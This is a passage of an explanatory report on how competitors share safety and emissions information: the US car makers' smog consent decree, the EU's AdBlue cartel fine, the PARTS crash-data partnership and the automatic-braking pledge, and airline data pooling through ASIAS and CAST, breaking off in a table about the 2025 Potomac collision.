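No court ever tried these allegations. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The civil suit that followed sought only an order against future misconduct, not damages. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The judge approved it on 29 October 1969 without hearing testimony, and the companies did not admit to any of the allegations.

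Several states and cities tried to stop the settlement. They wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability, because either would have helped them sue for treble damages. The companies refused to sign anything containing an admission, and the judge ruled against the states and cities. Attorney General John Mitchell defended the settlement by arguing that a trial might take ten years. The companies later complained that the suit had practically forced them to settle, because any engineer who kept cooperating risked being accused of knowingly breaking the law.

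The states and cities sued anyway, but an appeals court rejected their claims for damages. They also asked for an order requiring the companies to install pollution controls on cars already sold, which Judge Real refused in 1973. In his ruling, he assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices that were ready or nearly ready. But he held that antitrust courts exist to restore competition, and that the plaintiffs were asking him to reduce air pollution instead.

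Real thought the car makers' conduct had sometimes "bordered on" trickery, but he noted that the plaintiffs no longer sought to prove any specific delay in developing the controls. The size of the harm is therefore unknown, and the case is stronger evidence of what such a programme makes possible than of what this one did.

### What the decree forbade

The full decree appears in an appendix to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The decree prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls or restraining one another's decisions about when to install them. They had to leave the cross-licence within 120 days and license the patents already in it royalty-free to anyone who asked. They could no longer promise each other future patents, exchange confidential applied research, restrict publicity or jointly appraise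 outsiders' patents.

The decree still let the companies share basic research on emissions, methods of measuring them and information for testing advanced prototypes. This left them most of what they needed to agree on how much a car polluted, but each company had to decide independently how far to cut its cars' emissions.

Another provision of the decree barred the companies from making joint statements to regulators about whether, or how soon, they could meet an emission standard, unless the agency had authorised one in writing. It also barred them from agreeing not to file statements of their own. Federal law required officials to consider technological feasibility when they set standards, and they depended heavily on the industry's data. If every car maker gave the same answer, officials had no easy way to learn that one company could do better.

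The bans on joint statements and on exchanging confidential research were due to expire after ten years unless the government sought an extension. In November 1981 the court withdrew its approval of a deal not to renew them because the Justice Department and the companies had not followed the required procedure, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982). The modified judgment of 1982 was much looser. It expressly allowed joint research and development and let the companies agree to share future patents or limit publicity if they sent the department a copy of the agreement. But for another five years it still barred the companies from agreeing on installation dates.

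The plaintiffs' own lawyers told Real that the companies were by then "competing like crazy". The decree may have helped, but federal emission standards had been tightening since the 1968 models and would have pushed the companies to work harder even without it.

### How three German companies limited a tank

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. One way to remove them is selective catalytic reduction, in which the car sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. The urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

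Up to a point, more AdBlue means cleaner exhaust, but it also empties the tank sooner. Volkswagen's *Euro 6 EU emissions standards* lists tanks of about 9, 13 and 18 litres for three of its vans, and notes that consumption varies with driving style and temperature. On average, though, the arithmetic is simple:

*AdBlue used per kilometre = tank size ÷ distance between refills*

Companies that agree on a maximum tank size and a minimum distance between refills have in effect agreed on the most AdBlue their cars will use per kilometre. If a hypothetical 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use one litre per 1,000 kilometres. To use 1.5 litres, it needs either a 24-litre tank, which takes up space and adds weight, or a refill about every 10,700 kilometres, which annoys the driver.

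Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings on these systems. According to a 2021 letter from the European Commission's competition department, *Case AT.40178*, they coordinated tank sizes and refill distances between June 2009 and October 2014. They also told one another how much AdBlue they assumed their cars would use on average in Europe. A company could use that figure to estimate how much cleaning its rivals planned.

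The companies could do all this while complying with the emission limits. Every car had to meet a legal minimum, so a manufacturer could compete on clean exhaust only by doing better than that. OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021) reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to do so but avoided competing on it. In her view, they had also denied customers the chance to buy less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). A company that beat the limit comfortably would also have shown regulators that they could tighten it.

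It is unclear how many customers would have taken that chance, since a driver pays for the larger tank while most of the benefit goes to other people. The American companies had raised much the same objection in 1970. The Commission could apply Article 101 without answering this question or estimating how much extra nitrogen oxide the cars had emitted, because it found that the coordination was by its nature capable of restricting competition.

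### The fines and the companies' replies

The fines came to €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, while Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*.

Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) sets out the discounts behind these amounts. Daimler's immunity saved it about €727 million. Volkswagen received 45% off for cooperating with the investigation and 10% for settling, a total of 55% under the Commission's rules. BMW received only the 10% for settling. The Commission also took 20% off every fine because it had never applied cartel law this way before. Working backwards from the final fines gives starting figures of roughly €1.4 billion for Volkswagen and €518 million for BMW.

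These discounts give each member of a secret agreement a reason to report it before the others do. They matter particularly in technical cases, because an outsider who saw three similar tanks could easily assume that ordinary engineering explained the resemblance.

All three companies acknowledged their part in the cartel, but BMW did not accept that it was an ordinary one. BMW called the case "uncharted territory" and stressed that the investigation did not concern prices or sales territories and that the company had not cheated on emissions tests, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*. BMW objected that the Commission had still calculated the fine by its standards for classic cartels, with only "a certain reduction". Volkswagen was considering legal action, according to media accounts cited in DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875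 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021).

BMW had reason to call the case novel. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* confirms that the Commission had never before treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel. But Article 101 expressly mentions such limits, so a careful lawyer could have seen that the agreement might be illegal.

The companies also argued that they had limited the size of the tanks to create a customer-friendly refilling system. This argument is less convincing because, although drivers benefit when every pump fits every car, a pump that fits a small tank will also fill a large one.

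### What the companies were free to do together

The Commission's letter also covers eight other kinds of joint work on the same exhaust systems. The competition department saw no reason to investigate any of them further. That is weaker than a formal ruling that the work was lawful, and the letter gives only the department's view, but the reasons in it are unusually specific.

| Joint work | Why the department left it alone |
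|---|---|
| Software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company set the dosing data for its own models |
| Focusing joint development on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Quality requirements for parts | They were minimums, and each company could demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply one fluid for all such cars |
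| Warnings to refill the tank | Buyers seemed unlikely to choose a car for its warnings, and common ones helped drivers who changed cars |
| Planning a refill network | The cars needed one, and companies shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form |
| Joint position on future emission laws | It served only to influence legislation |

The companies discussed both the filler neck and the tank, which are parts of the same assembly. The size of the tank affects how well a car cleans its exhaust, but a standard neck does not. The department drew a similar distinction with the dosing software, which the companies could write together because each decided separately how much AdBlue its cars would use.

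The European Commission accepted that companies planning a refill network could pool anonymous totals to estimate how much AdBlue drivers would need. But it treated the car makers' direct exchange of their assumptions about average consumption as part of the infringement. Even anonymous totals only partly conceal each company's figures when just three companies contribute.

### How far the rule about ceilings goes

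Most of this evidence supports the rule that rivals may build common tools and interfaces and set minimum standards, but may not agree on the most that any of them will do. The alleged American agreement barred companies from installing a device before a common date, and the German agreement limited how much they would clean emissions. In both cases the companies ran the exchange themselves, without a trusted intermediary.

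The 1955 cross-licence is harder to classify. It set no ceiling, and Real saw nothing illegal in it, but it reduced what a company could earn by inventing first. The Justice Department insisted on ending it in 1969, then in 1982 accepted a judgment that let the companies share future patents again if they reported the agreement. A sharing agreement can evidently weaken competition without setting a ceiling, and whether its benefit is worth that depends on how much private reward companies need to develop the next invention.

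Joint lobbying is also hard to classify. The American decree barred the companies from jointly telling regulators what they could achieve, while the European department accepted a common position on future emission laws. The department accepted the talks only as an attempt to influence legislation and warned the companies not to use them to coordinate their conduct in the market, which narrows the difference. Still, when three companies agree to tell lawmakers that a stricter limit is impractical, each learns something about what the others intend to build.

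An agreement to hold back cleaner technology also does harm only if some company would otherwise have gone further. The settlements left that largely untested, although the states alleged that some American companies had been willing to install the crankcase device a year earlier. The agreements themselves are also some evidence that a company might have gone further, since a company that is sure its rivals will wait has little need for a promise from them.

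## Car makers pooling crash data and promising automatic braking

American car makers now share safety data in a way that avoids most of the dangers of the smog programme. Through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which began in 2018, they send records of cars they have already sold to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE acts as the trusted intermediary, as it already did for airlines. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is also a member and supplies most of the crash reports.

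PARTS has mainly studied automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Twenty car makers promised in 2016 to make this technology standard, and the crash data can help show how much that promise improved safety.

### From factory records to pooled results

A police report doesn't reliably list a car's safety features, and a car maker doesn't know which of its cars later crashed. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) sets out how MITRE puts the two together:

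1. Nine makers gave MITRE records covering 98 million vehicles. Each record listed the vehicle's driver-assistance features, when it was built and sold, and whether it went to a private buyer or a fleet.
2. NHTSA and the Michigan State Police supplied police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023.
3. States describe crashes differently, so MITRE converted the reports to common terms. It recorded the point of impact, for example, as a position on a clock face with 12 at the front of the car.
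4. MITRE matched the two sets of records by vehicle identification number, the 17-character code unique to each vehicle. This gave 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash that the features are meant to prevent.
5. MITRE analysed the matched data and published only pooled results. Each category of vehicle, such as minivans or small SUVs, had to include models from at least three makers.

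The crash records contain little about a maker's future models, unlike the papers on upcoming emission controls that American companies exchanged in 1968. Each maker can compare its own cars with the pooled figures but can't see the figures for any one rival.

The federal government pays for the whole partnership, and the makers contribute data and staff time. Thirteen makers have supplied data at some point, and the participants sell about 90% of new cars in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. Each member, including NHTSA, has one vote, and nothing goes ahead unless all members agree. Any member can leave at any time.

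### Cars with and without automatic braking

People may drive cars with automatic braking more, or in heavier traffic, so crash counts alone would be misleading. To account for this, PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure, comparing rear-end crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another vehicle hit that car from behind. Automatic braking should prevent the first kind and have little effect on the second, so the number of the second kind indicates how much the cars were exposed to traffic.

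| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The estimated reduction is

*1 − (ratio with braking ÷ ratio without braking)*

which comes to about 58% from these raw counts. But cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather and several other factors, PARTS put the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

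The method could overstate the benefit if cars that brake automatically stop more abruptly and so get hit from behind more often. PARTS later checked this using mileage data for individual vehicles. The mileage-based method showed a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% from the crash-based method, which suggests that any such bias is small.

PARTS could not tell whether a driver had switched the system off, so the estimate probably understates the system's effect when it is on. Few of the newest cars lacked automatic braking, so PARTS had little to compare the equipped cars with and had to assume that crash rates for model years 2020 to 2023 followed the earlier trend.

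### What the studies found

Automatic braking improved over time. It reduced rear-end crashes by an estimated 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% in 2021 to 2023. The reduction was smaller for full-size pickup trucks, and among the vehicles studied it increased by about 4% for each 1,000-pound decrease in vehicle weight.

PARTS estimated that automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists had a much smaller effect, reducing crashes that injured them by 9% (interval 3% to 14%). Lane departure warnings alone had no clear effect, but systems that also steered the car back into its lane cut single-vehicle road-departure crashes by about 5%.

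Later in 2025 PARTS used the same vehicles to study injuries. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives these results for rear-end crashes:

| Worst injury in the crash | Estimated reduction | 95% interval | Crashes, with and without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 and 467,498 |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 and 37,663 |
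| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 and 4,680 |

The effect on the worst crashes is smaller and less certain, but still large. One maker would struggle to measure it alone, since all nine together had only 1,064 such crashes among cars with automatic braking.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examined 495,253 rear-end crashes to find where automatic braking might be falling short. Cars with the technology made up an unusually large share of the crashes involving older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. These associations don't measure how well the brakes worked, but engineers can use them to decide what to investigate.

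### What it costs to hide the brands

An average of 49% could combine one maker's 60% with another's 38%, and a buyer choosing between the two would want to know each maker's figure.

PARTS has evidence that automatic braking works better in some models than in others. The makers gave it the results they had submitted to NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers. Automatic braking prevented fewer crashes in models that had missed the programme's criteria, but PARTS did not name those models. Buyers can consult the programme's ratings, but these come from track tests, which the makers run and NHTSA checks selectively. Because buyers can't use the PARTS results to find out which brands do best on real roads, no maker gains or loses customers from the study because of how well its automatic braking works.

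An average also hides how well the best systems perform. NHTSA needs to know this when it decides how strict a rule should be, because it shows what is feasible. Officials in the 1960s faced a similar problem when the car makers answered them jointly about pollution controls. PARTS decides by consensus, so the least willing member effectively limits what it can study. Any one maker could veto a study that compared brands, even though the government would be paying for it.

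Still, a partnership that named brands might not last, because the makers with the worst results would have the most reason to leave. The studies would then lose data on the cars where it was most needed. PARTS could reduce the harm from secrecy by publishing the gap between the best and worst makers without naming either. A maker can also allow others to identify it. University of Michigan researchers, for example, have published results for General Motors cars alone.

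### The promise of March 2016

NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by insurers, challenged car makers in September 2015 to fit automatic braking as standard. Ten agreed that month, and by March 2016 twenty had, representing more than 99% of the American market. They promised to fit it to virtually all cars and light trucks up to 8,500 pounds by 1 September 2022, and to heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025.

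Unlike the alleged smog agreement, the promise set a latest date and not an earliest one, so any company could go sooner.

The required performance was modest. A car had to warn its driver of a collision and pass track tests at 12 and 25 mph (NHTSA 2016). It passed if the brakes took at least 10 mph off its speed in either test, or 5 mph in both. A car approaching an obstacle at 25 mph could therefore still hit it at 15 mph. The slower impact has 64% less energy, because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed. Taking 10 mph off a car travelling at 62 mph removes only about 30% of the energy. The promise also set no requirements for protecting pedestrians.

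Makers filed letters of commitment and annual progress reports in a public docket, and the product tester Consumer Reports helped monitor their progress. The makers themselves attested that their brakes met the standard. The promise to equip "virtually all" cars meant 95% of production, and cars with manual gearboxes did not count at first.

Unlike PARTS, the promise produced figures for every brand. The table combines early figures from NHTSA with later ones from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each year runs from September to August, so the last column covers the first year after the 2022 deadline.

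| Share of lighter vehicles with automatic braking | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi | 73% | over 95% | over 95% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler, later part of Stellantis | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

In 2019, Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo reached the target of fitting automatic emergency braking to 95% of their vehicles. By the following summer ten makers had done so, but five still fitted it to less than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis went from 43% to 96% in one year. The last five makers reached the target in the year to August 2023, so all twenty kept the main promise.

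Car makers were slower to fit automatic braking to heavier trucks. In 2023 General Motors fitted it to 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, Stellantis to 47% and Ford to 78%. General Motors still met the 2025 target early, because the target applied to a maker's total production. A company whose heavier trucks made up less than 5% of its output could meet it without equipping any of them.

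### The stricter rule and the lawsuit

Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to write a binding standard for automatic braking. The agency proposed one in May 2023 and issued it in spring 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe requirements far beyond those of the promise:

| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
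| Highest speed at which the brakes must act | 25 mph | 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them by day and in darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Main deadline | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |

By NHTSA's estimate, the rule would avert at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota and Volkswagen, which had signed the 2016 promise. In November 2024 the agency clarified some of the wording but refused several of the changes they wanted. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without doing much for safety.

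On 17 January 2025 the association asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the rule. It argued that stopping without contact from 62 mph was "practically impossible with available technology", as Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) reported. The new administration began reviewing the rule a week later, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

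On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that in preliminary tests 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also invited comments on whether the requirements are practicable and on the danger of cars braking when nothing is in the way. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

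Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that makers had more than five years to comply. The 90% figure is weak evidence, because a car's automatic braking can meet the 2016 standard and still fail badly at 62 mph. NHTSA's tests give the makers' complaint some support, but a 2025 model's failure doesn't prove that makers couldn't have fixed the problem by 2029, and they try to fix it partly because they expect a deadline.

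### Did the promise speed up safety or delay it?

When the makers signed, NHTSA estimated that the promise would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a rule could. IIHS (2016) calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. The comparison was based on a rule taking effect in 2025 at the earliest, which was probably optimistic. Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had completed six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

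It is harder to know what the makers would have done without a promise. Audi, Volvo and a few others were so far ahead that it probably made little difference to them. IIHS and Consumer Reports also rewarded good braking systems in their ratings, which gave every maker another reason to fit them. Almost the whole industry signed, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. The best evidence that the promise mattered is when the late finishers caught up. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each fitted automatic braking to between 70% and 75% of their vehicles in the last year before the deadline, and to between 96% and 99% in the next. Redesigned models may explain some of these jumps, but four makers with different product cycles would be unlikely to make them in the same year by chance.

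The promise set a weak standard, and NHTSA later described the systems as "low-speed" braking, but makers were free to exceed it. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* reported that by 2019 many cars could detect pedestrians, although the promise didn't require it. The PARTS results also suggest that makers did more than the minimum. A car could meet the promise by hitting an obstacle more slowly, yet cars with automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes. The collision warnings that the promise required account for some of that reduction, but brakes better than the minimum probably account for some too.

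There is less evidence on whether the promise delayed a stronger rule. NHTSA proposed its rule seven years after the promise, and only because Congress had ordered it to. Officials may have treated the promise as good enough, but the agency was late with most of its rules, so the delay does not show that they did. NHTSA had said in 2016 that it would continue its regulatory work. IIHS, which helped broker the promise, later petitioned for the rule to cover pedestrians in the dark, so at least one sponsor did not treat the promise as a substitute for a rule. The industry did mention the promise when opposing the rule. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the press release announcing the lawsuit, presents the voluntary commitment as background to the case.

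The evidence suggests that the promise brought basic automatic braking to American cars sooner, at least to those from the slower makers. But it set no schedule for raising its standard, although the makers could have added a second stage with higher test speeds or a pedestrian test. The promise also let them stop reporting once they reached the target. After 2023, it gave companies no reason to improve their automatic braking, except on heavier trucks, so further pressure had to come from ratings, customers or the law.

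## Airlines sharing flight data and incident reports

MITRE pooled confidential records for American airlines for about a decade before it did so for car makers. The airline programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, pays for it. Airlines send MITRE data recorded on ordinary flights and their crews' accounts of mistakes and hazards. Almost all of these flights landed safely, so the programme can look for dangers before they kill anyone.

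The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides what to do about aviation hazards. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed it in 1997, after 13 major US airline accidents killed 841 people in 30 months. A White House commission had called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

The members also had a commercial reason to cooperate. According to an article in AeroSafety World (2007) by an FAA analyst who took part in the work, CAST estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and expected its plan to cut that to $32 per flight. The plan would cost the industry and the government $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year. These are CAST's own estimates, but even a tenth of those savings would cover the cost.

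### From one flight to a pooled study

Airliners record their speed, height and many other measurements throughout a flight. Airlines can download the recordings and search them for risky events, a practice called flight operational quality assurance. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier owned by American Airlines, used its recordings to count how often its pilots received automatic instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It combined this count with those of emergencies, abandoned take-offs and other events in a single safety index, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a 2025 crash.

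A flight recording shows what an aircraft did, but often not why. Many airlines therefore ask crews to report mistakes and hazards through the Aviation Safety Action Program. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 report from a crew that had landed on a taxiway instead of the runway. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights.

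A committee from the airline's management, the union and the FAA reviews each report and looks for a way to correct the problem. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and another programme matches their reports with pilots' reports of the same event.

Airlines that belong to ASIAS send their recordings and reports to MITRE, which removes identifying details and combines them with radar and weather data. By 2024, ASIAS had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and had access to recordings from more than 32 million flights.

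MITRE uses the pooled data to study particular hazards, track known ones, and give each airline a confidential comparison with the group. PSA told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear, so the comparison can come late.

When a study finds an industry-wide hazard, CAST looks for a remedy. Its members send senior officials who can commit their organisations. Membership is voluntary, but members expect one another to support whatever they agree on. An airline can still turn down a particular remedy, but FAA inspectors check whether it has considered the risks that ASIAS and CAST have identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

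### Why crews report their own mistakes

A pilot who admits to landing on a taxiway could lose a licence or a job. The Aviation Safety Action Program reduces that risk, because an accepted report can't be used to discipline the pilot. A review committee accepts a report only if the pilot files it promptly, it includes enough detail for someone else to evaluate it, and any violation was inadvertent and free of gross negligence. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. Outside the programme, the FAA still takes legal action over reckless behaviour, flagrant violations and refusals to correct a problem.

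These exceptions keep the programme from becoming a general amnesty. They also leave some doubt about protection in the cases where a pilot has most to lose, because distinguishing an honest mistake from gross negligence requires judgement.

Crews and airlines also need to know that the FAA won't publish what they send. A 1996 federal law bars the agency from disclosing volunteered safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering more and that withholding the information is consistent with its safety duties. An FAA rule, Part 193, implements the law and covers accepted reports. But the law restricts government agencies, so it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering an airline to produce its own copies in a private lawsuit.

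NASA runs an older reporting system, which it and the FAA set up in 1976 so that crews could report to an agency that doesn't regulate them. The FAA can't use these reports in enforcement. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the reports in a database that anyone can search, so people can learn about a hazard without learning who reported it.

Protection from punishment is not enough to make people report hazards. The NTSB found that Army helicopter pilots near Washington generally felt free to raise safety concerns, yet the pilots in one brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the 2025 crash. They didn't explain why. Research on other pilots suggests that some find reporting too much effort or doubt that it will change anything. Fixing reported problems, such as broken taxiway lights, therefore probably encourages reporting as much as promising immunity does.

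### Who controls the pooled data

Each airline owns the data it submits, and no other participant can see it directly, according to ASIAS's *About*. Participants may use the pooled information only to find, track and reduce problems across the whole system, not to punish anyone. A board of government and industry members decides which studies go ahead, as ASIAS explains elsewhere.

The board also controls what accident investigators can see. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information only about specific US airline accidents, and the board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board would probably let the NTSB publish a study comparing an accident caused by ice in the fuel system with the experience of many airlines. Such a study would show how a system behaves without comparing one airline or crew with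 another.

These limits make it easier for competitors to take part. A flight recording contains little information about an airline's fares or future plans, and an airline can't use the pool to advertise that it makes fewer mistakes than its rivals. But passengers can't use the pool to choose a safer airline either, and the same is true of the car makers' crash data. Another drawback is that the agreement with the NTSB prevents the country's independent accident investigators from searching the pool for patterns before a crash.

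### How the industry tackled crashes into terrain

CAST's first project concerned crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger. Such crashes accounted for 11 of the 77 serious accidents on US airlines between 1987 and 2000, according to *Fatality Risk Overview*, a presentation on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

In autumn 1997 CAST appointed a team to analyse ten well-documented crashes from several countries. For each crash, the team set out the sequence of events, identified what people had done wrong or failed to do, and suggested remedies. It ended up with 106 possible remedies and scored each for how well it would work.

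A second team then considered whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public. This left eight projects. The team also asked whether the industry could adopt a remedy without a lengthy regulatory process, which made early action more likely but put any remedy that needed a new rule at a disadvantage. A voluntary group that chooses measures this way will tend to pick those its members can readily accept.

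Terrain warning systems are one of the main defences against accidentally flying into the ground. They compare an aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and sound an alarm if it gets too close. The FAA required them on US airliners by 2005. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever crashed this way.

Pilots then reported that the warning systems were sounding alarms that seemed wrong or overcautious, and the FAA found that pilots were starting to discount them. An accident report could have revealed this only after a crew had ignored a genuine warning. ASIAS analysed the conditions in which alarms sounded when aircraft were in no danger, and CAST adopted two measures to reduce these false alarms.

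The FAA says pilots later reported fewer alarms, but doesn't say how many fewer. The drop is encouraging but inconclusive, because pilots may also stop reporting alarms they have grown used to.

### What the 83% figure measures

The fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA. NASA gave the same figure when it described an airline trade association's nomination of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) for the Collier Trophy, an aviation award CAST later won.

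Fatality risk here means a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight:

*fatality risk = sum of the share of people killed in each accident ÷ number of flights*

In this measure, an accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5, so a crash that kills all 20 people on a small aircraft counts as much as one that kills all 200 on a large one. Excluding hijackings and other security events, accidents between 1987 and 2000 added up to 43.9 full planeloads in about 118 million flights, or roughly one in every 2.7 million. Crashes into terrain accounted for 8.5 of those planeloads.

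The 83% can't come from simply comparing deaths in 1998 and 2008. One person died in US airline accidents in 1998 and three in 2008, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. The total rose to 52 in 2009. A single crash can change a year's total so much that a useful comparison has to cover several years or rely on a model.

The FAA doesn't show how the 83% was calculated, but CAST's method for an earlier estimate of 73%, for 2007, is public. The team took past accidents, weighted each by its severity and estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk. It then adjusted for how far airlines had carried out the project. Suppose a crash killed everyone on board, a warning system would have had an 80% chance of preventing it, and three-quarters of aircraft now have the system. In simplified form, CAST would credit the system with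 preventing 0.6 of a planeload of deaths (0.8 × 0.75). The 73% was therefore an estimate, based partly on expert judgement, of what the safety projects ought to achieve. The 83% may come from the same model.

Later accident data suggest the improvement was real. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, with deaths equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads. The annual average fell from 3.1 planeloads between 1987 and 2000 to about 0.6, a drop of 81% even before adjusting for any growth in the number of flights.

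It is less clear how much of this came from sharing data. ASIAS started in October 2007, so it can hardly have contributed to a fall that ended in 2008. For most of that decade CAST worked mainly from accident reports, although some airlines had begun exchanging safety information at private meetings in the late 1990s. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and ASIAS data had supported only the last 22.

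The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. Crashes into terrain had become much rarer long before CAST existed. US airlines had about two fatal crashes of this kind a year until the mid-1970s, according to SPANS, an FAA notification service for pilots. The 11 accidents in CAST's records for 1987 to 2000 average fewer than one a year.

Flying was becoming safer in other countries too. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, found that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings between 1988 and 1997, and one per 2.7 million in the next ten years, as MIT News reported. The death rate fell by about half even though most of the world's airlines didn't belong to an American programme. China and other countries adopted some of CAST's measures, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the American improvement would have happened anyway. The best case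 for CAST is that it got competitors, unions and regulators to agree on which dangers to tackle first, and pooled flight data later helped it find smaller ones.

### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA jet flying for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with it over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

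The helicopter was following a charted path called Route 4, which passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter over the river's eastern shore at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. On the night of the crash, the helicopter was above 200 feet.

ASIAS searched its data after the crash and found 15,214 encounters near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a commercial aircraft and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

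In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the data on the 15,214 encounters came from a voluntary reporting system, FlightGlobal reported. According to the final report, the counts came from radar, not from crews reporting near misses. In many of the encounters, the pilots may have seen each other and kept apart as intended. The encounters made up 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights. The closer ones still happened about twice a month, and nobody was routinely counting them.

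### Why nobody acted on the data

Several organisations had part of the evidence:

| Organisation | What it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
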